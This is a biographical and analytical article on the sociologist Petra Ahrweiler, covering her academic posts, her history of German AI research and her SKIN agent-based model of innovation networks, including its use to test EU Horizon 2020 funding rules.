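# Petra Ahrweiler: career and work in the sociology of technology and social simulation

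## Who is Petra Ahrweiler, and what posts has she held?

Petra Ahrweiler is a German sociologist who studies how new technologies come about, how they affect society, and how governments might steer them. Since 2013 she has held the chair of Sociology of Technology and Innovation, Social Simulation, at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz. She is best known for SKIN and AI FORA. SKIN, which she built with Nigel Gilbert and Andreas Pyka, is a computer model of how firms and research institutes learn from one another. AI FORA is an international project on the use of AI in decisions about who receives welfare.

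Her field, the sociology of technology, treats machines and software as products of social life. Researchers ask who decides what engineers build, and what happens to work and institutions once people use the result. Technology assessment is a related but more practical field, in which researchers examine the likely social consequences of a technology to advise policymakers and the public, ideally while there is still time to change course.

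Ahrweiler uses an unusual tool in both fields, the agent-based model. A researcher writes a program containing many individual actors, such as firms or universities, gives each of them rules to follow, and lets them interact. The researcher then observes how the whole system behaves, which is not programmed directly. Social simulation is the use of computer models, especially agent-based ones, to study social processes.

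### Hamburg, Berlin and Bielefeld

Ahrweiler received her Diplom in sociology, then the standard first degree, from the University of Hamburg in 1990, according to the CV in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Prof. Dr. Petra Ahrweiler* (2024). She also studied law, journalism and political science there, according to *Petra Ahrweiler new Director of European Academy Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler GmbH* (Europäische Akademie Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, 2013). The Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, Germany's national scholarship foundation, supported her studies and then her doctorate from 1986 to 1994.

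Ahrweiler received her doctorate from the Free University of Berlin on 24 April 1994 for a study of how AI research became an academic field in Germany. In her CV, she lists Werner Rammert, a sociologist of technology, beside the degree, presumably as her supervisor.

From 1996 to 2000, Ahrweiler worked towards her habilitation on a fellowship from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of academic research. The habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate that German scholars have traditionally needed to become full professors. Candidates submit a second large piece of research, and a faculty that accepts it grants them the right to teach the subject independently. The University of Bielefeld granted Ahrweiler hers on 15 November 2000, for a study of simulation as a tool for research on science and technology.

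The DFG then gave her a Heisenberg Fellowship, which she held from 2000 to 2007. The programme supports researchers who already qualify for a professorship while they prepare for a senior post. From 2002 to 2005 she had funding for an individual membership in EXYSTENCE, a European Union network on complex systems.

It is less clear whether she held a post at Hamburg during these years. Her CV lists none there after her studies. The academy published two announcements of her appointment on the same day in April 2013. According to the English one, she had been "Professor of Economic Sociology" at Hamburg and had built up a new research programme on innovation there. According to the German one, the Europäische Akademie's *Neue Leitung an Europäischer Akademie Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler GmbH* (2013), she had simply taught at Hamburg before moving to Dublin in 2007. It is therefore reasonably certain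 that she taught there, but not that she was a professor. A temporary stand-in professorship, common in Germany among people waiting for a chair, would reconcile the two versions, but that is a guess.

### Dublin and MIT

In 2007 Ahrweiler, a sociologist, moved to University College Dublin's Michael Smurfit School of Business as a full professor. She worked there for some years on technology and innovation management and on innovation policy.

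She founded the university's Innovation Research Unit and directed it from 2009 to 2013. Her research in this period was largely on innovation networks, the groups of firms, universities and other bodies that develop new products or knowledge together. She edited the volume *Innovation in Complex Social Systems* (2010), and in 2012 she, Gilbert and Pyka delivered a report to the European Commission on using network analysis to track the effects of policy changes. When she left Dublin, she was advising the Commission's department for information society and media, which had ordered the report, and coordinating ManETEI, an EU project on strategies for dealing with the economic effects of emerging technologies.

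Ahrweiler writes in her CV that she held the Dublin chair from 2007 to 2015, but Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's profile page *Prof. Dr. Petra Ahrweiler* places the post before 2013. She may have formally kept the Irish position for two years after leaving it in practice. The university does not explain the overlap.

While working in Dublin, Ahrweiler also held a visiting role in the Engineering Systems Division of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sources differ on her title and dates. Her CV lists her as guest professor and member of faculty in one place and as a research fellow in another, both from 2008 to 2013. The academy's German announcement gives a guest professorship ending in 2012, while the English one lists her as a member of the "external faculty". None describes it as a permanent post, and she was a full professor in Dublin throughout.

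### The European Academy in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler

Ahrweiler returned to Germany in 2013 to run the Europäische Akademie, a small research institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, a spa town south of Bonn. The academy was a non-profit company that had existed since 11 March 1996, according to the Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler (2008), the local district's yearbook. It was one of the new institutions that the region received as compensation for the German government's move from Bonn to Berlin, according to Land Rheinland-Pfalz's *Beteiligungsbericht 2017* (2017), the state's report on the companies it partly owned.

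The state of Rhineland-Palatinate owned 75 per cent of the academy, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the national research organisation for aviation and space, owned the remaining 25 per cent. The academy was small, with an average of 23 employees in 2016 and about €1.45 million in grants that year, half of which came from the state.

The academy's task was technology assessment. Its owners wanted it to investigate and judge the effects of future developments in science and technology, and to pass on its findings to people in politics, research and business. Besides specialist knowledge of how to do things, it was to supply what the state called *Orientierungswissen*, knowledge that helps people decide how to deal with the results of research. Carl Friedrich Gethmann, a professor of applied philosophy, was its founding director and led it until 2012.

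The owners appointed Ahrweiler as director and chief executive on 27 March 2013. The post came with a professorship at Mainz, and the university immediately gave her leave to take up the directorship.

Ahrweiler brought a different discipline and different methods to the institute. In June 2014 it announced a new name, EA European Academy of Technology and Innovation Assessment. The old German name had referred only to the consequences of scientific and technical developments. Ahrweiler said the new one had to reflect that "we are also doing research on innovation now" (EA European Academy, 2014). She also wanted an English name because the institute worked with partners from all over the world.

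The main novelty was a simulation facility, the EA Lab. Researchers there combined empirical studies with network analysis and agent-based modelling to test competing strategies on a computer before anyone put them into practice. This lets technology assessment go beyond expert debate about the effects of, for example, a new funding rule. A modeller can run the same artificial population of firms and institutes with and without the rule and compare the outcomes. The comparison is only as good as the rules the modeller writes for the agents, so the lab's empirical studies mattered as much as its computing.

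In November 2016, Ahrweiler spoke to more than a hundred guests at the academy's twentieth anniversary in Bonn. According to the institute's summary, *20 Jahre Forschung zu Technikfolgenabschätzung und Innovation* (EA European Academy, 2016), she described a second use for the lab, as a place where many social groups could contribute their own expertise to research. She wanted the academy to take an active part in the changes around climate, resources and energy as well as analyse them. By then the institute was promising *Gestaltungswissen*, or knowledge for shaping things, while the state still used the older term about orientation.

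Ahrweiler's work on responsible research and innovation also reflects the idea that outsiders should take part in research. Under this approach, which the European Commission promoted in the 2010s, researchers and companies should consider the ethical and social consequences of their work as they do it, together with the people it will affect, rather than leave this to regulators afterwards. Ahrweiler was a leading researcher on GREAT, an EU project about how to govern such efforts. The profile of her by CECAN, a British research centre on policy evaluation, lists GREAT among her main projects.

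This interest led to several publications. In 2015 she gave an interview for a book on responsible innovation, about whether governments can bring it about by direct intervention or whether it has to grow as a social innovation. A magazine article, "Research can be more responsible with the right Partner", followed in 2016. The main academic paper, which she wrote with Gilbert and three other colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2018, a year after she had left the academy. It is about the role of civil society organisations, such as patients' groups and environmental associations, in European responsible research and innovation. These organisations matter to the approach because they are the obvious candidates to speak for the public inside a research project, but inviting them is mostly a formality if their presence changes little about what the researchers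 do.

During the same years, Ahrweiler was ethics adviser to Eyes of Things (EoT), an EU technology project. The project team announced her appointment in *Prof. Dr. Petra Ahrweiler is new Ethics Advisor in EoT*.

The academy's managers spent part of 2016 developing the EA Lab to attract more outside funding, and a high income from such funding was still among their goals for 2017. A fall in grants may explain this. According to the state's accounts, the state's grant stayed at €732,900 in both 2015 and 2016, while grants from all other sources fell from roughly €798,000 to €716,000. Other income rose by about €42,000, which made up half of the loss. Two years of figures are too few to judge whether the funding strategy worked.

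Ahrweiler's term ended on 31 July 2017, and Stefan Latussek took over as managing director the next day. In its report, the state gave no reason for the change.

The academy continued under a new owner and name. Rhineland-Palatinate sold its 75 per cent stake to DLR in February 2019, according to the Ministerium der Finanzen Rheinland-Pfalz's *Beteiligungsbericht 2019* (2019). By March 2020 DLR listed a wholly owned company in the same town, the Institut für qualifizierende Innovationsforschung und -beratung (IQIB). Its statement of purpose repeats the academy's almost word for word, and the German science press service files the academy's old announcements under the new name (idw, *IQIB*), so the two are the same institution.

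IQIB still assesses the consequences of technology, but it has moved towards consulting and training. The disaster-prevention association DKKV reported that IQIB opened new premises in the town's historic thermal baths in September 2025, where guests could learn about courses for smart-city managers and a project on AI-supported data systems for disaster management. DLR's current description of the company does not mention agent-based modelling.

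### Mainz and the TISSS Lab

Ahrweiler has held her professorship at Mainz since 2013, but because of the leave she could not give it her full attention until 2017. That year she became director of the Technology and Innovation Sociology / Social Simulation (TISSS) Lab at the university's Institute of Sociology. There she has continued the combination she introduced at the academy, now within a university department and without having to run a company.

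The lab is small. Its largest project so far is AI FORA, which Ahrweiler coordinated until December 2024. The university now lists AI FORA among the completed projects on the lab's home page, along with PEERE, on peer review in science, and the lab's part in CECAN. The work on peer review led to a 2020 article in *Nature* on ways for journals to share their data about reviewing, which Ahrweiler signed with more than two dozen colleagues.

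The lab has also brought academic meetings to Mainz. In September 2019 the university hosted the fifteenth Social Simulation Conference, the annual conference of the European Social Simulation Association, and Ahrweiler edited the proceedings with her colleague Martin Neumann. In July 2024 Mainz hosted the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, where she chaired the social science track.

Since 2000, Ahrweiler has sat on the selection committee of the Studienstiftung, which once sponsored her, and has assessed research programmes and projects for the European Commission. She has been on the editorial board of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* since 2015 and has published much of her research there.

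### Honours

Ahrweiler won the Kurt-Hartwig-Siemers Prize in 1994 for her doctoral thesis on AI research in Germany. In 2001 the Centrale für Mediation, a German organisation for the professional settlement of disputes, gave her its science prize for her habilitation thesis, a book on simulation whose main title translates as "Information Technology and Communication Management". The link to mediation is also evident in her publications over the next two years, on software that helps people in organisations manage conflicts. A third award, in 2010, was for the best paper in CROSSROAD, an EU initiative on the use of information technology in government and policy modelling.

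Her memberships are better evidence of her standing among other scholars. In 2010 she joined AcademiaNet, a database of outstanding women researchers from all disciplines. Scientific organisations nominate the researchers, who cannot apply themselves. In 2015 she became a member of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, also by invitation, though a sociologist is a less obvious choice for it than an engineer. Acatech advises politicians and the public on technology, which is close to what her own institute in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler was doing at the time.

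From 2020 to 2022 she was president of the European Social Simulation Association, which promotes research and teaching in the field and the practical use of its models. She sat on its management committee from 2012 to 2024. In 2020, when governments were suddenly relying on computer models during the COVID-19 pandemic, she and ten other modellers published a call to action on the role such models should play in a crisis.

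In 2024 the Falling Walls Foundation, which holds a yearly science summit in Berlin, named Ahrweiler a finalist in the social sciences and humanities category of its Global Call. The foundation received more than 1,100 nominations from over 300 institutions across all categories.

Ahrweiler still holds the Mainz chair. In 2024 she became sole editor of the Springer book series *Artificial Intelligence, Simulation and Society*.

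## What did her early research say about AI as a science?

In her doctoral study, Ahrweiler asked how a contested research programme becomes an established academic field, using AI research in West Germany as her case. In the mid-1970s, a small group of young scientists pursued AI there, and most universities rejected it. By the end of the 1980s, the field had professors, international conferences and a national research centre. She published the study in 1995 as *Künstliche Intelligenz-Forschung in Deutschland*, with a subtitle that means "the establishment of a high-tech subject".

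Sociologists of technology distrust the explanation that universities accepted AI once it began to work, because people have to commit money and careers to a technology long before anyone knows whether it works. A reader can recover much of Ahrweiler's explanation from the citations of her book in Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski's *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a history of German AI by two social scientists in Dortmund. They class the book as sociology of knowledge, the study of how groups come to hold something to be true.

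### From invisible college to high-tech subject

Ahrweiler found that the field was based on an idea she called the information-processing thesis. According to this thesis, human cognition is the result of processing information, and thinking is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs and can be written as formal rules, so a computer could reproduce it. She called the thesis the "shared belief" of AI researchers. Nobody had proved it, but it gave people working on very different technical problems a reason to regard one another as colleagues.

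In the 1970s these people formed what she called an "invisible college", a group of scholars who share an outlook and exchange ideas informally but have no institution of their own. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, some worked on proving theorems by computer, others on language or on images and patterns. About 30 of them met at the University of Bonn in February 1975 and agreed to circulate a newsletter. Its first issue, dated 25 May 1975, is the earliest document of German AI research. American and British critics had by then turned against AI because its early promises had failed, but the German group took little notice.

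AI had difficulty with its neighbouring disciplines. Informatics, the German name for computer science, was itself new and insecure, as Seising (2023) recounts in his introduction to the Deutsches Museum's volume *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*. Mathematicians and electrical engineers had each wanted to keep informatics as a minor subject within their own degrees. The first curricula contained a great deal of mathematics, partly because many of those involved feared that informatics would not last and wanted graduates to be employable as mathematicians. The federal government's national programme for informatics research at universities, which began in 1970, covered 13 fields, from automata theory to applications in law and public administration, but did not include AI. Informatics was still struggling for respectability, so its researchers had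 an understandable reason to keep their distance from a more speculative subject.

AI still received public money, though at first indirectly. According to Gebhardt and Giesecke's 1997 comparison of biotechnology and AI in Germany, *Die Spezifität der Entwicklungspfade in der Biotechnologie und der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, the federal government supported AI from 1966 to the late 1970s through three general data-processing programmes, without a separate budget line. The politicians' interest was economic. Ahrweiler quotes Hans Matthöfer, research minister in the 1970s, who called the new information technologies modern key technologies and a factor of production.

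She called the next period the *Aufbruchphase*, the phase of departure. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the German informatics society about the commercial prospects of expert systems, programs that apply the recorded knowledge of specialists to tasks such as diagnosing illness or finding faults in machines. Two years later Japan launched a ten-year programme to build computers that people could talk to, and Western governments took this as the start of a race. The European Commission responded in 1984 with the ESPRIT programme, which had a budget of 750 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. In Germany, Kaiserslautern created the country's first professorship in AI in 1983, IBM opened an institute for knowledge-based systems in 1985, and government and industry founded the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 1988.

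Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski draw on Ahrweiler in analysing this boom. Science, politics and business had formed a loose alliance, which innovation researchers regard as typical of a new high-tech field. The scientists wanted posts and equipment, the ministry wanted a response to Japan, and the companies hoped for products. On this account, AI became a discipline because all three groups could hope to get what they wanted from the same research, well before anyone had shown that it would deliver.

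AI did not meet these expectations, or did not meet them soon enough. Expert systems were complicated and expensive to introduce, and few customers could tell whether the systems would be profitable. Ahrweiler wrote of *Erwartungsenttäuschungen* (disappointed expectations), which led important backers to withdraw. Companies cut their AI laboratories from the end of the 1980s, and several later gave up their shares in DFKI.

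Ahrweiler was therefore describing how a field became established while its commercial supporters were leaving it. This was possible because chairs and institutes are hard to abolish, and they remained after the optimism that had led to their funding faded. Jörg Siekmann, who held the Kaiserslautern chair, wrote in 1994 that the boom had left behind a research structure unmatched elsewhere in Europe.

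Gebhardt and Giesecke, by contrast, judged in 1997 that AI had moved from research to industry rather well in Germany, and much better than biotechnology had. Federal funding had not prescribed the content of AI research, and industry had many different uses for the results. Their verdict differs from the gloomier account partly because they counted AI techniques wherever firms had built them into other products, such as automation systems for car plants, while the gloomier account is mainly about expert systems sold as such. Ahrweiler's explanation fits the gloomier account better, since it depends on backers who expected a particular product and did not get it.

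### East Germany, and a science under negotiation

Ahrweiler also published two shorter accounts. One of them, "KI West und KI Ost" ("AI West and AI East"), appeared in 1995 in a book on sociology and AI edited by Werner Rammert. It compares how AI became institutionally established in East and West Germany. The comparison suits her question because the two states shared a language and an academic tradition but had opposite political systems, so differences in how AI developed are likely to come from the institutions around it.

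East Germany had AI research to compare with West Germany's. Alfred Kobsa, a computer scientist in Saarbrücken who wrote about East German AI while the state still existed, reported that the Academy of Sciences and the computer manufacturer Robotron had worked on AI since the early or mid-1970s. Western researchers knew many of the results, for instance from regular congresses on automated language analysis. This work was under way at about the time of the Bonn meeting, but in a state academy and a state-owned company, and a Western-style alliance with private firms was not possible. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski use only Ahrweiler's account of West Germany. They cite what is evidently this chapter on the federal government's information technology programme, which concentrated on AI and related topics and was a response to the international race.

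"Negotiating a New Science: Artificial Intelligence" followed in 1997, in a volume on universities and the knowledge economy edited by Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff. The editors were known for their "triple helix" model, in which innovation comes from increasingly close relations between universities, industry and government. West German AI in the 1980s closely fits this model. The title also sums up her general position that people negotiate a new science as well as discover it.

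### What later historians have added

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski have made the fullest recent use of Ahrweiler's doctoral study. They combine it with documents and 16 interviews of their own, three of them with retired members of the first generation of German AI researchers, and extend the account to ChatGPT. They argue that AI is a "promising technology", driven in each period by a renewed promise of what it will do. In the 1980s the promise was commercial. Since the 2010s it has also been social, and AI is expected to help with climate change, care for the elderly and the inclusion of disabled people. They again find an alliance of researchers, companies and ministries behind the promise, now coordinated by acatech, the academy to which Ahrweiler belongs. The pattern she described for the 1980s had returned on a larger scale, although they did not expect another collapse to follow soon.

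Seising is more critical. He calls her book a valuable insight but objects that it leaves out the technical debates, wrong turns, successes and failures of the separate branches of AI, and how these branches affected one another as well as business and politics. The last part of the objection is surprising, because Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski draw heavily on her account of those relations. He probably means that she treated them for the field as a whole and not branch by branch.

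The museum's historians set out to fill this gap in a project that ran from 2019 to 2023, using archive work and more than 40 recorded interviews. They followed individual people and programs. Hans-Hellmut Nagel, for example, was a physicist who had worked at the particle laboratory CERN before he turned to analyzing image sequences in Hamburg. Gerd Veenker, a mathematician, was writing programs to prove theorems in Tübingen in the 1960s, probably before anyone else in Germany. A group at the Institute for the German Language moved from linguistics towards AI with a question-answering system called PLIDIS, but failed to achieve what it had promised.

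These cases qualify her account somewhat, because they show that AI in West Germany grew out of several disciplines and that some of its future members had been working for a decade before the invisible college met. But the project still centres on her question of why universities rejected AI for years and then made it a well-funded subject. Seising's volume adds technical content that a sociological account of the whole field can easily miss, but it does not overturn her explanation.

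### From studying AI to simulating science

German AI became a discipline only once, so a study like this cannot establish, even with more archival evidence, whether it would have done so without the Japanese programme or if informatics had been more open to it. A researcher can make that comparison in a simulation. Agent-based models also suit the subject because it is hard to connect individual scientists' choices of problems and colleagues with the discipline that results from them.

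During the later 1990s Ahrweiler moved from studying AI to using computers as a research method. Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Computer Simulations in Science and Technology Studies* (1998) was, according to its publisher, the first book on its topic. Its 13 chapters include models of how a scientific discovery came about, how technologies evolve and how a research community can get locked into one paradigm. In the chapter *Modelling science as an adaptive and self-organising social system*, Klüver (1998) noted how few examples of such work existed in the sociology of science. In the chapter that shares the book's title, Ahrweiler and Wörmann (1998) told the history of the people who were attempting it. They called this group, which included Ahrweiler herself, an "invisible college", the term she had used for the early AI researchers.

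Her own model in the volume, written with Rolf Wolkenhauer, was SiSiFOS ("Simulating Studies on the internal Formation and the Organization of Science"). It belongs to a family of models that represent possible knowledge as a landscape in which some places are harder to discover than others. Researchers can use such models to study how a community's organisation affects what it finds, for example whether everyone explores the easy places and neglects the difficult ones.

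In a second line of work, Ahrweiler used theories as the agents. "Theories in (Inter)Action" presented an early version in 1998, and theories are also central to her 2001 habilitation book, *Informationstechnik und Kommunikationsmanagement*, on network simulation for research on science and technology. Her starting point was that scholars of different schools often cannot or will not work together, because they use the same words for different things and disagree about what an explanation is. Philosophers of science had tried to connect theories in one formal network, but had left out contemporary sociological theory as unsuitable. Ahrweiler wanted a method that would exclude nobody and not force all theories into one language.

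In a short position paper in 2011, she proposed to solve this by having the theories observe one another. The modeller turns each theory into an agent with its own concepts and its own rules for connecting them. All the agents receive the same description of a case in everyday language, and each interprets it in its own terms. Each agent then checks whether another has made the same connection, the opposite one, or one that contains its own or forms part of it, and which concepts regularly occur together. If there is enough overlap, the program suggests that the theories could cooperate. If two theories both address a point but nothing matches, the program marks it so that a human reader can switch between the two interpretations.

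Comparing whole patterns of use guards against mistaking a shared word for agreement. An economic theory and a theory of interior design may both contain the word "bank", but the surrounding concepts soon show that it means different things. One agent may also find a second compatible with itself while the second does not find the first compatible.

Ahrweiler tested a prototype on two books about how science works, one by the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina and one by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. The test case was an invented story about the birth of a new discipline, roughly the subject of her doctorate. The program found many conflicts between the two theories but also a possible exchange. In both theories, scientists apply methods that have already worked in similar situations, but Kitcher treated the similarity as evident, and Knorr-Cetina's theory could supply criteria for it.

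The other test, which goes back to the habilitation book, used a dispute about whether innovation in the European car industry is gradual or radical. The program suggested combining the two views, with gradual change in car distribution as a whole and radical change in some segments. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little tested a prototype for mediating between opposing positions in client projects, which helps explain why the book won a prize from a mediation organisation.

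These results are modest. A careful reader of Knorr-Cetina and Kitcher might have noticed the same opening without a computer, and the results depend on how fairly the modeller translated each book into rules. This is the translation problem Ahrweiler wanted to avoid, though others can at least inspect the rules. In 2011 she announced a full paper on both cases, but the publication list in her CV from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz contains no later title that fits, except a new edition of the 1998 chapter.

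Leydesdorff, who had co-edited the volume containing her 1997 chapter and wrote a paper with her in 2014, raised a more basic objection to agent-based models of science. The agents in these models are people or institutions, and Leydesdorff (2015) argued that the models therefore miss the intellectual organisation of the sciences, which exists above the individual level and has its own dynamics. This objection applies to most simulated research communities, but less to Ahrweiler's theory agents, because there the ideas themselves interact. She did not take that line of work much further, and by 2001 she was already publishing with Gilbert and Pyka on simulated innovation networks, the work that became SKIN.

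## How does the SKIN model work, and what was it used for?

SKIN simulates an industry in which each firm turns part of its knowledge into a product. A firm earns money if somebody buys its product, and otherwise has to learn something new before its capital runs out. Ahrweiler and her colleagues first used such models to study why firms form innovation networks, and later to test funding rules for the European Commission.

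Nigel Gilbert, a sociologist at the University of Surrey who had edited the 1998 volume on simulating science with Ahrweiler, contributed the method, agent-based modelling. He wrote in *Computational Social Science* (2005) that agent-based models broke through in the social sciences in the 1990s.

Andreas Pyka, an economist then at Augsburg and later at Hohenheim, brought the question of why research alliances between companies persisted when economists had long expected them to be temporary. In biotechnology, for instance, economists thought that the big drug companies would soon master the new methods themselves or that start-ups would displace them, but neither happened. Pyka and Saviotti (2001) modelled how such alliances could become a lasting way of organising research in *Innovation Networks in the Biotechnology-Based Sectors*. Ahrweiler, who listed a research centre for media and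 politics at the University of Hamburg as her address on the early SKIN papers, compared case studies of real networks to find what they had in common.

### The forerunner of 2001

Gilbert, Pyka and Ahrweiler worked together on an EU project about self-organising innovation networks, which combined case studies with simulation, and described the resulting model in *Innovation Networks* (2001). Instead of a market, the model had an "innovation oracle" that scored each firm's idea by its position on a landscape of hills and valleys that the firms could not see. Ideas on higher ground earned greater rewards. After each success, the oracle lowered the ground at that spot and raised it slightly nearby, so that firms were rewarded for imitating a rival but not for repeating the same innovation.

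The researchers adjusted the model to two real industries. One was British mobile communications, where a single network included all the relevant organisations. Nearly every firm in the simulation cooperated, but one run ended with a very large network and three smaller ones, and another with a single network. The British government had helped create the real network, but the model contained no government. The researchers concluded that a single network could arise without such help but probably would not.

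The biotechnology runs started with a few rich firms and many small ones. Many of the small firms soon failed, and the survivors were those that found a large partner or joined a network with one. New firms arrived in waves after the first successful innovations. In the mobile communications runs, firms that exchanged knowledge for a long time became more alike, which made new ideas harder to find.

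Gilbert and colleagues chose different settings for each industry, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real networks form this way. But it does show that the same basic rules can produce two very different industries. They said they wanted to refine a theory, not to reproduce a particular network in order to make predictions.

### How a firm works in SKIN

Ahrweiler, Pyka and Gilbert (2004), in *Simulating knowledge dynamics in innovation networks (SKIN)*, replaced the oracle with a market. They kept the kene, the representation of a firm's knowledge that Gilbert had introduced in 1997 by analogy with genes. A kene is a list of units, each made of three numbers:

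- The capability, C, stands for a field such as biochemistry and runs from 1 to 1,000.
- The ability, A, stands for a technique within that field, such as a method of filtering, and initially runs from 1 to 10.
- The expertise level, E, records how well the firm has mastered the technique and also starts between 1 and 10.

A firm selects some of these units as its "innovation hypothesis", its idea for a product. The program converts them into a product number:

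P = (C₁ × A₁ + C₂ × A₂ + …) mod N

N is the number of possible products, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. As an invented example, suppose N is 1,000 and a firm selects four units, with capabilities 120, 45, 310 and 80 and abilities 3, 7, 2 and 5. The sum is 360 + 315 + 620 + 400 = 1,695, so the firm makes product 695.

It also needs inputs, which the program derives by applying the same formula to parts of the hypothesis. If the first two units determine one input and the last two another, the firm has to buy products 675 and 20. If nobody sells one of them, the firm cannot produce anything. What a firm can make and whom it depends on are therefore tied to what it knows, though the numbers themselves have no technical meaning.

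The firm chooses the cheapest supplier and, among similar offers, the one with the highest quality, which depends on abilities and expertise. It raises its product's price after a sale and lowers it after a failure, but never below cost. When the firm produces, the expertise level of every unit in the hypothesis rises by one, while all the others fall by one. The firm forgets any unit whose level reaches zero.

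A firm whose product earns too little does incremental research, raising or lowering one ability by one. If this helps, the firm continues in the same direction; otherwise it tries another unit at random. In the example, raising the second ability from 7 to 8 changes the product from 695 to 740, which may have customers. A firm close to bankruptcy does radical research instead, replacing one of its capabilities with a random new one and forming a new hypothesis.

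In *Simulating knowledge-generation and -distribution processes in innovation collaborations and networks*, Pyka, Gilbert and Ahrweiler (2006) printed a different formula that adds up only the capabilities. The capabilities in the example add up to 555 whatever the abilities are, so incremental research can still improve a product's quality but can no longer turn it into a different product. Anyone comparing results from SKIN therefore needs to know which version produced them.

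Firms can also learn from each other. Each one advertises the capabilities behind its current product and keeps the rest of its kene hidden. A firm looking for a partner considers previous partners first, then suppliers and customers, and finally everyone else. A firm with a "conservative" strategy prefers partners with similar capabilities, while one with a "progressive" strategy prefers partners with different ones. Partners copy the units in each other's hypotheses, but at a lower level of expertise, because outside knowledge is hard to absorb.

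A successful firm with partners can start a network. The program treats the network as an additional firm, with its own capital and a kene made from its members' hypotheses. The network passes on any profits above its starting capital and dissolves if it goes bankrupt. Large profits also attract start-ups, which copy what a successful firm has advertised and begin with an expertise level of 1.

### Experiments with learning and partners

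Pyka and colleagues tested whether networks last in the model and what kind of partner a firm should choose. They ran eight scenarios, each starting with 500 firms. The scenarios differed in whether they included 50 large firms, whether firms used the conservative or the progressive strategy, and whether the threshold for accepting a partner was low or high. A large firm had ten times the usual starting capital.

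Many small firms failed early in the standard scenario, but networks continued to form over 2,500 steps. The population grew faster under the conservative strategy in three of the four comparisons. With large firms and a low threshold, for example, the trend was 0.241 additional firms per step under the conservative strategy and 0.001 under the progressive one. In the fourth comparison, with large firms and a high threshold, the population shrank slightly under both strategies.

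Choosing similar partners therefore seems to have helped, although Pyka and colleagues gave only one growth figure for each scenario and did not state how much repeated runs differed. The lasting networks are also less surprising than they appear, because the rules favour networks from the start. A network gives its members a second chance of profit while they carry on with their own business.

Pyka and colleagues also reported that the conservative strategy produced "scale-free" networks, in which a few members have very many links and most have few, as in real biotechnology. The evidence for this is weaker, because they inferred the pattern from the sizes of the networks rather than the number of links each firm had, and few of the networks had more than ten members.

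In a follow-up paper, *Learning in innovation networks* (2007), Gilbert, Ahrweiler and Pyka compared how different learning activities affected firms' performance and concluded that innovation and learning are important. This result is unsurprising, because firms in the model that have unsold products must learn or go bankrupt. In a 2011 study, the three added universities to the simulated industry and found that firms became more competent, their knowledge became more varied and innovations spread faster than they did without universities.

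Other researchers have since adapted SKIN to the biotechnology cluster in Vienna and to the European defence industry. A project from 2010 to 2015 adapted it to the Irish economy so that policymakers could try out measures for particular regions and sectors, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. More than 40 research groups have used the model, according to Ahrweiler's CV from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz.

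### Testing the rules for Horizon 2020

The best-documented use of SKIN is INFSO-SKIN, named after DG INFSO, the Commission's department for information society and media. The department was preparing for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of about €70 billion. According to a University of Surrey case study of its research impact, the department's evaluation unit hired Gilbert, Ahrweiler and Pyka to estimate the effects of possible changes to the funding rules.

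The agents were now universities and research institutes, large firms, and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The team added a fourth number to each unit of knowledge to record whether that knowledge was closer to basic or applied research. It also reserved some rare capabilities for SMEs, assuming that small specialists bring most of the new knowledge into research.

In the model, the Commission takes the place of the market and publishes a call that lists the capabilities it wants. Organisations have six steps, each representing one month, to form a consortium. They ask previous partners first, then partners of partners, then strangers at random. The Commission ranks the eligible proposals by average expertise and funds the best until the call's money runs out. The winners share knowledge and produce a publication or patent every three months.

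The team based the model's starting point on the Commission's records of projects funded in the first call of the previous programme (2007–2013). The records did not cover unsuccessful applicants, so the team added an estimated 3,000 organisations without funding. It then ran the model 15 times and compared the averages with what had happened in the first six calls.

| | Large projects, actual | Large projects, simulated | Small projects, actual | Small projects, simulated |
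|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded projects | 209 | 207 | 644 | 592 |
| Research institutes taking part | 599 | 570 | 786 | 810 |
| Large firms taking part | 458 | 501 | 522 | 692 |
| SMEs taking part | 462 | 520 | 747 | 805 |
| Average number of partners | 30.7 | 30.2 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| Clustering (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The team called this a good match, and it is for the number of large projects and their average number of partners. But the simulation put a third too many large firms into small projects and produced much less clustering, the tendency of an organisation's partners to work with each other. The weak clustering is a serious gap because cliques are part of what a study of research networks examines. About half of the simulated proposals succeeded, against a fifth in reality. The team argued that this did not matter because the model did not contain every possible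 applicant, but the difference makes the results on competition for money less certain.

The team first simulated the new programme under the existing rules. The number of proposals rose by 77 per cent and the number of funded projects by 42 per cent. The number of SMEs in large projects grew by 17 per cent, a larger increase than for large firms or research institutes. The network became denser, and more knowledge flowed within each project, but the average expertise in proposals fell slightly, from 5.1 to 4.8.

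Against this baseline the team tested changes to the rules:

- **Themes.** Adding or removing one of the eight research themes made no discernible difference to the network as a whole.
- **Size of consortia.** Smaller consortia led to more participants, more projects and more exchange of knowledge. Larger ones had the opposite effect and pushed SMEs to the edge of the network.
- **Money per project.** Higher monthly budgets attracted no additional participants or proposals and reduced the flow of knowledge, because the Commission could pay for fewer projects.
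- **Total budget.** A 10 per cent cut led to more proposals and fewer successes. A 10 per cent increase led to more projects and stronger links between consortia.
- **SMEs.** Starting with more SMEs produced more proposals and a larger share for SMEs in the consortia, but about the same number of projects.

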